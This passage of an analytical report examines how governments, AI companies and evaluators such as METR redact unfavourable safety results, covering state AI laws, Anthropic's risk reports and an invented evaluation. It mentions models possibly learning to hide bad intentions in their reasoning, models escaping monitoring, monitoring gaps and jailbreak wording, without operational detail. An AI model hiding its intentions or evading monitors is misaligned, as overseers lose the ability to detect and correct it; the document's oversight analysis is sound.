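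One of the missing figures was the fleet's average availability of 61%, which Inside Defense notes was below the Pentagon's own target. The security argument for hiding it has some merit, because an enemy would like to know how many aircraft the United States could send into a war. But an average for the whole fleet doesn't show which squadrons are short of aircraft, or when. The count of deficiencies is even less useful to an enemy, since it didn't come with a description of them. Dan Grazier, the watchdog group's analyst, agreed that the plane's radar signature and specific cybersecurity weaknesses should stay secret, but he found nothing of that sort in the removed passages and thought they were mainly embarrassing.

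The explanation may lie partly in who chose the passages. Four House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) complained to the defense secretary that information had been withheld too broadly, and quoted the test office's former acting head as saying that the decision "ultimately rests with the services". The army, navy and air force were therefore deciding what the public could read of the office's independent judgments of their own weapons.

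The public edition also understated how much was missing. It included redaction notes for 22 weapons programmes, but Breaking Defense found controlled material on 58. Nothing told readers that material on the other 36 had been left out.

The office went back to a single public report a year later, after consulting Congress. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023) quotes its new director, Nickolas Guertin, defending the old arrangement because two editions had let the office tell Congress and Pentagon staff more. His point is fair, because an office with only a public edition may decide not to write some things down. Senator Elizabeth Warren had argued that officials would abuse the restriction to hide failures. The restored report disclosed unfavourable results, including that most soldiers who tried the army's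 new combat goggles had suffered at least one physical symptom, such as nausea or eyestrain, and that the F-35 programme was still issuing immature software.

The marking is still in use. American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report* describes how the Pentagon used it to stop Congress's auditors from publishing a report on the same aircraft but did not say which information was sensitive.

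### California's voting machines

California kept closer to the simple rule in 2007, when it published security test results for electronic voting systems that were still in use. Its secretary of state, Debra Bowen, had hired computer scientists to test them. The work began on May 31, according to the digital rights group EFF, and the security results were public about two months later. Bishop (2007) reported in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that his teams had compromised all three systems they attacked. Bowen announced that they had bypassed physical and software security in every one, and IT World Canada counted 15 documented problems.

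The details someone would need to repeat the attacks went into confidential annexes. The California Secretary of State explained the arrangement in a summary of a follow-up test of another system in 2008. The testers wrote public reports on every part of the work, and private ones that "went into greater depth on security-sensitive information".

Bowen could publish before the manufacturers had repaired anything because she had another way to reduce the danger. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* records that on August 3 she tightened the security requirements and conditions of use for certain systems. The state's presidential primary was six months away, so counties had time to change how they stored, checked and used the machines. TSA had no such time because passengers were already waiting to be screened.

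The manufacturers' one good objection was that Bishop's teams had deliberately ignored the procedures counties use to protect the machines, so a real election would be harder to attack than the tests implied. Bishop stated this condition in his summary, so readers could allow for it. Each manufacturer also had 30 minutes to reply at a public hearing. The Brad Blog's *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen’s ‘Top-To-Bottom Review’ of Voting Systems*, an unsympathetic account, says that Diebold used about five minutes and that Sequoia recommended buying its newer machines.

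Another manufacturer, ES&S, had not cooperated properly with the review. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that refusing to cooperate carried no penalty, then added in an update that Bowen had withdrawn approval from the ES&S system used in Los Angeles County. AI evaluators can rarely impose a sanction like that, which is one reason they worry more about losing access.

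This review was fairly open, but in September the reports on one of its four parts, the manufacturers' documentation, were still missing without explanation. Gideon (2007), in *Only Three-Quarters Of the Review Reports Have Been Released*, reports that the press office said only that it did not know when they would appear, and asks whether the secretary of state was hiding something. A sentence giving the reason and a date might have prevented the question.

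### A filter failure published after the repair

Anthropic disclosed a serious failure in the August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that normally run to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon were off on the platforms where outside contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often not very thoroughly. The same error had switched off the logging, so nobody received a warning.

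Anthropic then used another of its models to search the stored conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from contractors it had asked to attack the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. But it said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed, and it raised its estimate of what the risk had been in February from very low to low.

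In April, an attacker could have learned from this finding where the gap was and that it was still open. By August the gap was closed, and an attacker who read about it learned mainly that Anthropic had made a mistake. The remaining risk was that other companies might have the same gap without knowing it. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for publishing, since rivals could then check their own systems. An attacker could check those systems too, but a company can inspect its own filters much more easily than an outsider can find a way past them.

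Because of the delay, for about four months after the filters were back on, anyone using the February report was relying on a risk rating that Anthropic would later withdraw. A brief notice in the spring, saying that the company had found and closed a gap in its biological safeguards, would have helped the public without helping an attacker.

Anthropic volunteered this bad news about itself, which is better evidence of good faith than a policy statement. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for the disclosures. He found several of them alarming but thought them moderately reassuring overall, provided Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Anthropic had described its list of failures as a representative sample, so readers had to trust its selection.

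Readers know of one omission because Anthropic asked one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to review part of the draft and published its criticisms. The model wrote that the company had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, and could have published an abstracted version instead. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but still left the incident out of the report.

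## How laws, codes and company policies state the permitted reasons

Anthropic's policy lets it redact a risk report for almost any reason, so the policy did not require it to show that publishing the incident would endanger anyone. American state laws limit the permitted reasons more strictly but cover fewer documents. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to keep information secret to prevent embarrassment, but neither these state laws nor the main company policies contain a similar clause.

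### California's list and New York's version of it

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to companies that train very large models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. For each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

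California's SB 53 lets a developer make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer must describe the "character and justification" of any redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for it permits, and keep the redacted information for five years.

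The act lists the only permitted reasons for removing material, and protecting a developer's reputation isn't one of them, so a developer that removes a bad result only because it looks bad breaks the law. The removal must also be "necessary". On a natural reading, this means a developer can't remove a whole paragraph if removing one clause would protect the public equally well. In the invented evaluation, the developer could remove the wording that got past the model's refusals, but it would normally have to leave the sentence saying that the safeguards fail.

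Because the developer must keep the original, an investigator could compare it with the redacted version once engineers have repaired a weakness, and judge whether the danger was real. But the redaction clause gives nobody a right to see the original, so the investigator would need some other legal power to demand it.

New York nearly adopted a much looser rule. The first version of its RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also allowed redactions to protect privacy and to prevent the release of "confidential information", according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A company could have tried to redact almost any private test result as confidential. After negotiating changes with lawmakers, the governor signed an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier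 AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops "confidential information" and has almost the same redaction clause as California's law.

Under New York's act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A document with unjustified redactions is arguably not compliant. The act gives private citizens no right to sue, so a journalist who suspects that a redaction hides damaging results has to persuade the attorney general to investigate.

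Under the act, a fall in the value of a company's shares also does not count as damage to property, so a developer's stock market losses don't count toward the billion dollars of damage that helps define a catastrophic risk. This provision is the closest the act comes to distinguishing harm to the public from harm to a company's standing, although it does not govern redactions.

Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information a model provides if people can already find it elsewhere in much the same form. The causal test for security-sensitive detail uses the same idea. The redaction clauses don't repeat the exclusion, but a reviewer could apply the same reasoning to the word "necessary", since removing a fact that anyone can look up usually doesn't protect anyone.

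### "Appropriate" redactions in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same redaction clause. Illinois is also the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor must describe any material deviation from those rules and assess the company's internal controls, so the report may well contain bad news. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions".

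The act does not define "appropriate". The better reading is that the general redaction clause applies, because it covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the same section, including the audit report. Under that clause, a redaction is appropriate only when it is necessary to protect one of the listed interests, and the developer has to describe and justify it. However, the paragraph on giving the report to state officials expressly refers to the general clause, while the paragraph on publication does not, so a company could argue that the legislature meant to allow it more freedom with the public copy.

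The developer may also impose security rules on the auditor, such as a ban on taking notes, to protect its trade secrets and "confidential business information". Confidential business information isn't one of the grounds for redaction, but protecting it could have a similar effect. An auditor who has signed a broad confidentiality agreement might leave an awkward fact out of the report, so the developer wouldn't need to redact it.

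Illinois provides one good check by letting the auditor see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The auditor also checks compliance with the redaction clause, so it can ask whether each removal was necessary. State officials may see less, because they have a right to request only a redacted copy of the audit report. But the act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected them to obtain some.

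### Summaries in the European code

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They may remove material to avoid undermining their safety and security measures, or to protect sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require them to mark these removals or explain them to the public, though the AI Office receives unredacted versions.

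The first of these grounds is narrower than "public safety", because the company must have in mind a particular protective measure that publication would weaken. The second is much broader than "trade secrets". A failed safety test is commercially sensitive in the ordinary sense, since customers may leave when they hear about it.

Companies can also leave bad news out of a summary without redacting anything. This is a problem in California too, where SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results, so a developer that omits an awkward result has no redaction to mark or justify. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A true but uninformative summary, like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", would be hard to challenge under that rule.

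### Anthropic's open list

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. The version that took effect in July, shortly before the August risk report, lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for redacting risk reports. But the reasons "include but are not limited to" those four, so Anthropic could redact a passage to avoid embarrassment without breaking this part of its policy. The company still promises to disclose in the public version that each redaction was made. It also aims to minimise redactions and briefly justify each one, though it warns that many justifications will be very high-level.

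One of the listed reasons, legal compliance, is partly under the company's control because it includes contractual obligations to third parties. A company takes on such an obligation whenever it signs a confidentiality agreement with a supplier. If the two then made an embarrassing mistake together, the company could cite the agreement as a reason to leave the mistake out.

The policy partly makes up for this looseness with outside review. Anthropic must commission a full review when a "significantly redacted" report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if its public version leaves out information so important that readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. This is a test of materiality, or whether a withheld passage would change a reader's view of the conclusions.

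For such a review, Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. It may not remove a passage from the reviewers' copy merely because the passage is sensitive or might leak. Besides assessing the report, the reviewers assess four aspects of the redactions:

- how extensive they are
- whether Anthropic's stated reasons are convincing
- whether they balance the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency
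- whether any of them is material to the reviewers' disagreements with the report

The reviewers must keep confidential information private but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

This is a stricter check on redactions than any in the three state laws. But it is required only when both conditions hold, and Anthropic's own executives and governing bodies decide whether they do. A heavily redacted report on less capable models needs no outside review unless the trust that helps govern the company requests one. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and can object if the public version omits too much. Reviews outside this process can have different terms. For example, Anthropic held a veto over METR's October review.

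### Contracts with outside evaluators

The state redaction clauses apply when a developer publishes a document to comply with the law. They don't apply when an evaluator such as METR publishes its own report, so California's clause did not require Anthropic to justify what it removed from METR's November study. The clause may also not cover some of a developer's own documents, such as a risk report that Anthropic publishes only under its own policy, because Anthropic handles some of SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. If a developer includes an evaluator's findings in its transparency report, the law covers that copy but not the evaluator's original.

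The evaluator's contract with the company sets the permitted reasons for redacting the evaluator's own report. When Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its offices in October 2026, it could not veto their published conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), an article on a French technology site. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material.

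A ban on vetoes protects unfavorable conclusions only if the evaluator can tell a conclusion from a sensitive finding. In the invented evaluation, "the monitoring software reads only part of the traffic" is both a conclusion about how careful the company is and a detail an attacker could use. The developer could demand that the sentence be removed without vetoing the report. The evaluator could then insist on replacing it with the less specific statement that the monitoring has gaps.

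The terms of METR's November study were broader still, since they let Anthropic redact any non-public information, whether or not publishing it would cause harm. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, including anything that would embarrass the company.

METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so Anthropic could remove bad news but could not stop METR from telling readers that something important was missing. However, METR found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove. SB 53 allows for the same difficulty by requiring a developer to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for it permits.

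OpenAI's published terms give the evaluator less protection. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers, who must submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it. OpenAI says it reviews this work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Those purposes are reasonable, but the excerpts don't limit its approval to them. The excerpts also don't require OpenAI to give reasons for refusing, and they don't let the tester announce that something is missing.

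OpenAI's contracts with testers define confidential information very broadly, to include the work testers produce and any information about OpenAI's business or technology that they obtain through it. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a tester might need OpenAI's permission even to tell readers that the company had a right of approval. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the contract excerpts itself.

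The rules on unreleased models matter most when results are bad. In an invented example, testers find in March that an early version of an OpenAI model helps with a dangerous task, and OpenAI releases a corrected version in April. The March result is still confidential in May because it comes from a version that was never released. The same applies to tests of versions without safeguards, which evaluators use to measure a model's full ability and which companies do not normally release. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the result would be mainly of historical interest.

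### METR's six levels

METR's confidentiality policy is meant to prevent leaks. It has six levels, from public to "internally siloed", and staff put the level at the start of document and chat channel names so that nobody has to remember it. The levels cover METR's relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding as well as test results. METR shares its own methods and tasks more widely inside the organisation and eventually publishes much of this work.

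A restriction level shows how widely information may be shared, but not why it is restricted. A dangerous prompt and the name of an unreleased model's developer could both be highly restricted, although only the prompt would help an attacker. The level is therefore a poor guide to whether METR can publish something later, and someone has to consider the reason for the restriction again.

One of the policy's rules does affect unfavourable opinions, because it tells METR staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Staff may point out that a company's safety framework lacks a particular component, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that a company has nothing close to a certain level of capability. The rule bars employees from hinting at secret results in conversation, whether good or bad, but does not stop METR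 from publishing a harsh conclusion in a report.

### The wording compared

| Rule | Permitted reasons | Excludes embarrassment by name? | Who has to justify a redaction? | Duty to mark the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance | No, but the list is closed | Developer | Yes, with a reason as far as possible |
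| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | No, but the list is closed | Developer | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315, developer's own documents | Same as California | No, but the list is closed | Developer | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315, published audit report | "Appropriate" redactions, probably for the same reasons | No | Probably the developer | Probably |
| EU code, public summaries | Protecting safety and security measures; sensitive commercial information | No | No stated duty to the public | No |
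| Anthropic's scaling policy | Legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety, privacy and unlisted reasons | No | Anthropic aims to, briefly | Yes |
| Anthropic's terms for METR's November study | Any non-public information | No | No stated duty | No, but METR may disclose redactions and whether they mattered |
| OpenAI's contract excerpts | Confidential information, very broadly defined; OpenAI must also approve the publication | No | No stated duty | No |
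| METR's confidentiality levels | Sorted by sensitivity, with no list of reasons for redaction | No | No stated duty | No |

An explicit ban on withholding results because they are embarrassing would add little to the three state laws, whose lists of permitted reasons already exclude embarrassment. It would add more to Anthropic's policy, where the list is open-ended, and to OpenAI's contracts. But a company that wanted to hide a bad result could still cite the permitted reason with the vaguest wording.

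### "Public safety" and "confidential"

None of the three state acts defines "public safety". The developer in the invented evaluation could say that revealing the failure of its safeguards would attract attackers, which is occasionally a good argument. It could also say that frightened customers would move to a less careful rival, or that public alarm would lead to bad regulation. Either of these last two outcomes could make the public less safe, but only because readers thought less of the developer. If "public safety" covers such harms, nearly any damaging result qualifies, provided the developer believes it is more responsible than its competitors.

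The verb in the rule also matters. Anthropic's July scaling policy protects information that "could be exploited to cause harm". Its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 had used a stricter test, allowing safety redactions only for text that "would directly increase misuse-related risk". Somebody choosing a model for an attack could exploit the invented model's 35% success rate, but the figure does not directly increase anyone's ability to misuse the model. A reviewer could therefore withhold the figure under the July wording but would probably have to publish it under the February wording.

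The February report was also stricter about redacting commercial information, allowing it only where publication would reveal more than the public benefit justified. The July policy leaves that judgment to outside reviewers, when there are any.

"Confidential" is a looser reason than "public safety" because a company can make almost any test result confidential by keeping it private, as under the *Argus Leader* rule. Anthropic's policy lists "other confidential business information" under intellectual property, and that phrase could cover a failed test that has nothing to do with how the company builds its models.

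The state laws' term, "trade secrets", is better, though none of the three acts defines it. In American law, a trade secret is generally information that is valuable because other people don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer could argue that a bad test result qualifies because the company would lose sales if people knew about it. The Sikorsky case suggests a good counterargument, since the court did not count a loss of reputation as competitive harm. But that case concerned a different statute, so a court would not have to follow it here.

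Even a well-meaning company can choose the wrong label. METR (2026) reviewed the February sabotage report, which had five redactions, four labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety. One of the four contained no intellectual property, although METR agreed it was commercially sensitive. METR would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security". It thought publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about one of them. Readers who could not see the redacted text could not have found these small labelling mistakes.

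## Tests a reviewer can apply, with a worked example

Readers who can't see a redacted passage have to rely on somebody who has seen it. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the complete text of a report on sabotage risk and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of a model acting on its own and contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic produced the report as practice for a kind of safety report that its policy would require for more capable models.

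### METR's four criteria

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) uses four criteria: scope, justification, balance and materiality. Anthropic's scaling policy now uses the same four for full outside reviews.

Scope means what kind of material is missing and how much. METR found the redactions relatively small. Anthropic had removed technical details about how it filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. It marked every redaction where it occurred. METR confirmed this publicly, so readers had some assurance that the rest of the text was intact.

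For justification, METR considered whether it agreed with Anthropic's two public reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. It agreed that the missing material fell under them, but its explanation relies on the commercial reason. The passages would have revealed more about how Anthropic builds its models, which would plausibly have helped competitors. METR did not describe how anyone could have misused them. It may not have been able to without revealing sensitive details, but readers can't tell how much of the missing text was dangerous and how much was only valuable to rivals. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report did better by giving a reason for each redaction in a footnote.

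METR weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency and found the result reasonable. In each case, it thought publishing the passage would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have made things worse.

METR requested only one change, on grounds of materiality. Anthropic had argued in part that Opus 4 was too unreliable at long, complex tasks to carry out serious sabotage. METR's confidence in this claim depended on evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. To extend the conclusion to the newer Opus 4.1, METR needed similar evidence comparing that model with Opus 4. Some of this evidence concerned effective compute, an estimate of how much computation would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic had redacted the effective compute evidence,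 and METR recommended providing a summary of it.

Anthropic then added a statement to the published report that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed, with METR. METR agreed that the estimates and details should stay private, and said these were the only redactions material to its assessment. Readers can learn from this summary that the evidence exists and that METR has seen it, but they still have to trust METR's reading of it. METR also had to trust Anthropic, because it could not directly verify the estimates.

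Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic also had to review METR's own review before publication. The two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information rather than approve conclusions about risk, and Anthropic made no changes.

The four criteria apply only to passages that a company wrote and then removed, so they can miss other problems in a report. Before the 2025 report came out, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning, since a model trained that way might learn to hide them. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had looked only at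 the redactions would have missed this problem because it didn't involve one.

The same gap appears in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which applied the four criteria to five redactions but did not review whether facts that Anthropic had told METR privately belonged in the report. Two of these facts were that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological flaws, and that an automated scan for bad incentives had failed on 4% of the model's training environments. Anthropic had not redacted either fact, because neither was in its report. METR published both, and neither was very damaging (the flaws had probably made the model look more capable than it was).

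### When the missing examples are unfavourable

In METR's review of October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues examined what Anthropic had written about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They worked only from the internal version of the August risk report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

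In 2025 the missing compute estimates supported Anthropic's conclusion, so removing them mostly made a sound claim harder to check. In 2026 the missing examples counted against the company, and someone who read only the public version would probably have thought too well of its monitoring. Both redactions could be called "material", so readers also need to know whether the missing passage would make them think better or worse of the claim. A reviewer can usually tell them this without describing the passage.

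METR did tell readers the unfavourable conclusion, that the omitted examples were worse than the published ones, although the examples themselves stayed private. There may have been a good reason to withhold them, since an account of how a model escaped monitoring can show how to escape it again. That reason would not have applied to a sentence in Anthropic's own report saying that the omitted examples were worse.

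A redaction statement can address materiality briefly when there is little to report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence that, except where METR notes otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything else important to the report's conclusions.

### Five questions about a disputed passage

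METR's criteria are suited to judging a set of redactions that a company has already chosen. A release reviewer often has to decide about one sentence while the developer is still arguing for its removal. Five more specific questions can help with that decision. Three adapt existing rules and practices. The other two, about reversing the result and removing the developer's name, are new and untested.

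**Who could do what with this passage?** A reviewer can ask a developer to describe the danger as specifically as the standard by McCaslin and colleagues requires of companies and Executive Order 13526 requires of officials. A usable answer is "A criminal with no training could paste this into the product and get past its refusals."

The reliability of the answer depends on how much the person giving it knows about the subject. A reviewer with no training in chemistry might see no use for a dull line in a transcript that a chemist would recognise as the step most people get wrong. If nobody can name a misuse, the passage is probably harmless, but for chemistry and biology a specialist should read it before the reviewer relies on that conclusion.

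**Would the developer object if the result were favourable?** The reviewer rewrites the sentence with the opposite result and the same amount of detail. A developer that wants to remove "staff saw a similar result before launch" would presumably publish "staff looked for such a result before launch and found none". Neither sentence helps an attacker, so the developer is objecting to the bad news. Sometimes the developer has already shown the answer by publishing the same kind of figure in an earlier year, when it was good.

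A developer may have a good security reason to publish a favorable result but withhold an unfavorable one. For example, it might announce that its safeguard catches 95% of attempts but try to suppress a rate of 5%, and it could be right in both cases because a high rate deters attackers and a low one encourages them. A difference in the developer's attitude is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, and it counts against the developer only if the explanation is poor.

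**Would removing the developer's name satisfy the objection?** If a developer would accept the sentence with "a developer" in place of its name, it is probably worried about its reputation, which suffers only if readers know whose model was tested. This is a thought experiment, not a proposed edit, because customers need to know whose safeguards failed.

The test gives the wrong answer when the name itself is dangerous, as when a finding would direct novices to one unusually helpful model. A developer may also reject anonymity out of embarrassment, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could guess which one it was. If the passage contains a training method, rivals could copy it without knowing whose it was, so the developer may be refusing only to protect a commercial secret.

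**Can less detailed wording support the same conclusion?** The reviewer looks for the least detailed sentence that would still lead a customer to the same decision. The Canadian guidance on jailbreaks, McCaslin and colleagues' partly redacted sample questions, and METR's 2025 request for a summary all depend on it being possible to remove detail without losing the conclusion.

A less detailed sentence can be true and still lead readers to assume too low a figure, as Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" shows. The reviewer should therefore check that the shorter version is accurate and compare what a reader would believe after each version. Sometimes no shorter version is enough. The bird flu laboratories, for example, needed the details themselves.

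**When does the reason expire?** Under Executive Order 13526, an official who classifies a document must also set a date or event for declassifying it. Similarly, a developer who wants a passage withheld can name the fix that would make it safe to publish. If the developer can't name one for an ordinary software fault, the reviewer should be suspicious.

But some dangers don't expire, so a developer that wants to withhold a detail about a pathogen indefinitely may be sincere. A date can also be precise and have nothing to do with security. Suppose a company that is selling shares on the 28th asks for silence until the end of the month. The reviewer should ask what will make the passage less useful to an attacker by that date.

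Only a plausible account of who could do what with a detail can justify withholding it on security grounds. Reversing the result and removing the name help the reviewer decide whether to believe that account. The last two questions limit how much to withhold and for how long. The answers don't add up to a score because the questions serve different purposes.

### Ten statements from an invented report

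The following example, including all its numbers, is invented. Evaluators have tested whether a model could break into small companies' networks and have drafted a report. The model is already on sale, and the developer has sent a list of objections to the draft.

| Statement in the draft | Objection | Verdict | Wording to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model completed 21 of 60 break-ins without human help | Developer: attackers will choose this model | Publish | Unchanged, with the 95% interval (24% to 48%) |
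| The safeguards do not reliably stop it | Developer: this is alarmist | Publish | Unchanged |
| The full wording that got past the model's refusals | Developer: anyone could copy it | Withhold until repaired | "Two testers got past the refusals in six hours" |
| Which part of the traffic the monitoring software does not read | Developer: attackers would use that part | Withhold until repaired | "The monitoring has a gap, which the developer plans to close by March 1" |
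| Staff saw a similar result a month before launch | Developer: this lacks context | Correct and publish | "Staff saw a similar result in an earlier version a month before launch" |
| How the developer halved its training costs | Developer: rivals would copy the method | Remove as a commercial secret | "The developer explained its training method, which did not affect our conclusions" |
| The solution to one of the 60 tasks | Evaluator: later models could learn it | Withhold until the test is retired | "In one task, the model had to move from one machine to another" |
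| The name of the engineer who switched off an alert | Developer: this invades the engineer's privacy | Remove the name | "An engineer switched off an alert during the test" |
| The model broke into 14 of the 15 networks that used a named router | Developer: attackers would look for that router | Disputed | "Success depended heavily on the equipment in the network" |
| Safeguards received 2% of the model's budget | Developer: rivals could work out the whole budget | Disputed | "Safeguards received less than 5% of the budget" |

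The objection to publishing the overall score has some merit because it names an actor (somebody choosing a tool) and an act. Suppose the developer advertised its previous model's score of 5% as a sign of safety. The test of reversing the result would then suggest that the developer objects to the bad news, but it could fairly reply that a low score doesn't attract attackers. Since this test doesn't settle the question, the reviewer has to consider the size of the danger. In the earlier calculation, the expected harm from publishing the score was tiny compared with its value to readers, so the score stays in.

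Calling the sentence about the safeguards "alarmist" is a complaint about its tone and doesn't identify anything an attacker could do. The reviewer can check whether the sentence overstates the evidence and publish it if it doesn't.

Reversing the result would mislead the reviewer about the wording that defeated the refusals. The developer would not mind if the evaluators published a failed prompt, but that is because it would be useless to an attacker. There is a clear danger that attackers would copy the working prompt, and removing the developer's name would hardly reduce it, since they could try the prompt on every popular model in a few minutes. The replacement gives the number of testers and the time they took, so customers can judge how strong the safeguards are.

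In the sentence about the monitoring gap, the reviewer has to keep the fact that there is a gap and remove its location. If the gap is not repaired by March 1, the evaluators can report that too, still without saying where it is.

The questions about the developer's motives don't apply to the task solution, because the evaluators themselves want to keep it private. They also help little with the training method, because the developer has never claimed that publishing it would be dangerous. For the method, the reviewer only needs to check that rivals could use it and that readers can understand the conclusions without it.

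### The two disputed statements

The model broke into 93% of the simulated networks that used this router and only 16% (7 of 45) of the others. A gang could use this finding to look for companies with the router, and a company could use it to decide to buy a different one. Suppose the manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody will issue a fix.

Removing the developer's name would not help, and removing the router's name would help but leave the owners unaware that the warning was for them. Writing "older routers" instead would alarm many people who are not at risk and would still narrow the gang's search. The danger also has no natural end date, because it lasts until the owners replace their routers, and they have little reason to do that until somebody warns them.

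The dispute is over how much a public warning would raise the risk for companies that keep the router, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 10,000 companies use the router, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in over the next year if the evaluators say nothing in public. Private warnings through suppliers would persuade 500 companies to replace it, leaving 9,500 × 0.01 = 95 expected break-ins. A public warning would persuade 3,000, but it would also raise the risk for the remaining 7,000 to some unknown level p. Publication is better if 7,000 × p is less than 95, so p must be below about 1.36%. A reviewer who expects 1.2% would predict 84 break-ins and publish, while one who expects 2% would predict 140 and refuse, though neither has good evidence for the estimate.

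The developer has its own reason to prefer silence, because "14 of 15" would make an embarrassing headline, but that doesn't make its security argument wrong. The reviewer might release the vague wording for now, have the evaluators warn suppliers and the government's cybersecurity agency, and set a date to recheck how many routers are still in use.

The dispute about the safeguards budget is different because nobody claims that publishing the share spent on safeguards would help an attacker. The developer has already announced that it spent $4 million on safeguards. If that was 2% of the budget, the whole budget was $200 million, and a rival could use that total to judge how cheaply the developer builds its models. But a year earlier the developer published the equivalent share, which was then 10%. The evaluators conclude that the developer is willing to publish the share when it looks good.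 The developer replies that it had not announced a dollar amount that year, so nobody could work out the total budget from the share.

Both are right about the facts. "Less than 5%" is a decent compromise, since rivals could infer only that the budget was more than $80 million. Readers would learn that the share had at least halved, but not that it had fallen by four-fifths, which the evaluators most want to report. To approve a more precise figure, the reviewer has to decide how much commercial harm the public's interest in the exact figure can justify. METR's balance criterion requires that judgment but doesn't include a method for making it.

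A short redaction statement for this report could read: "At the developer's request, we removed two details that could help attackers, one commercial secret and one person's name. We removed one test solution for our own reasons. We also made two findings less precise, though we would have preferred to publish both in full. Only those two changes could affect a reader's view of our conclusions." Readers would then know which changes were disputed without learning the missing facts.

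### How often trained reviewers agree

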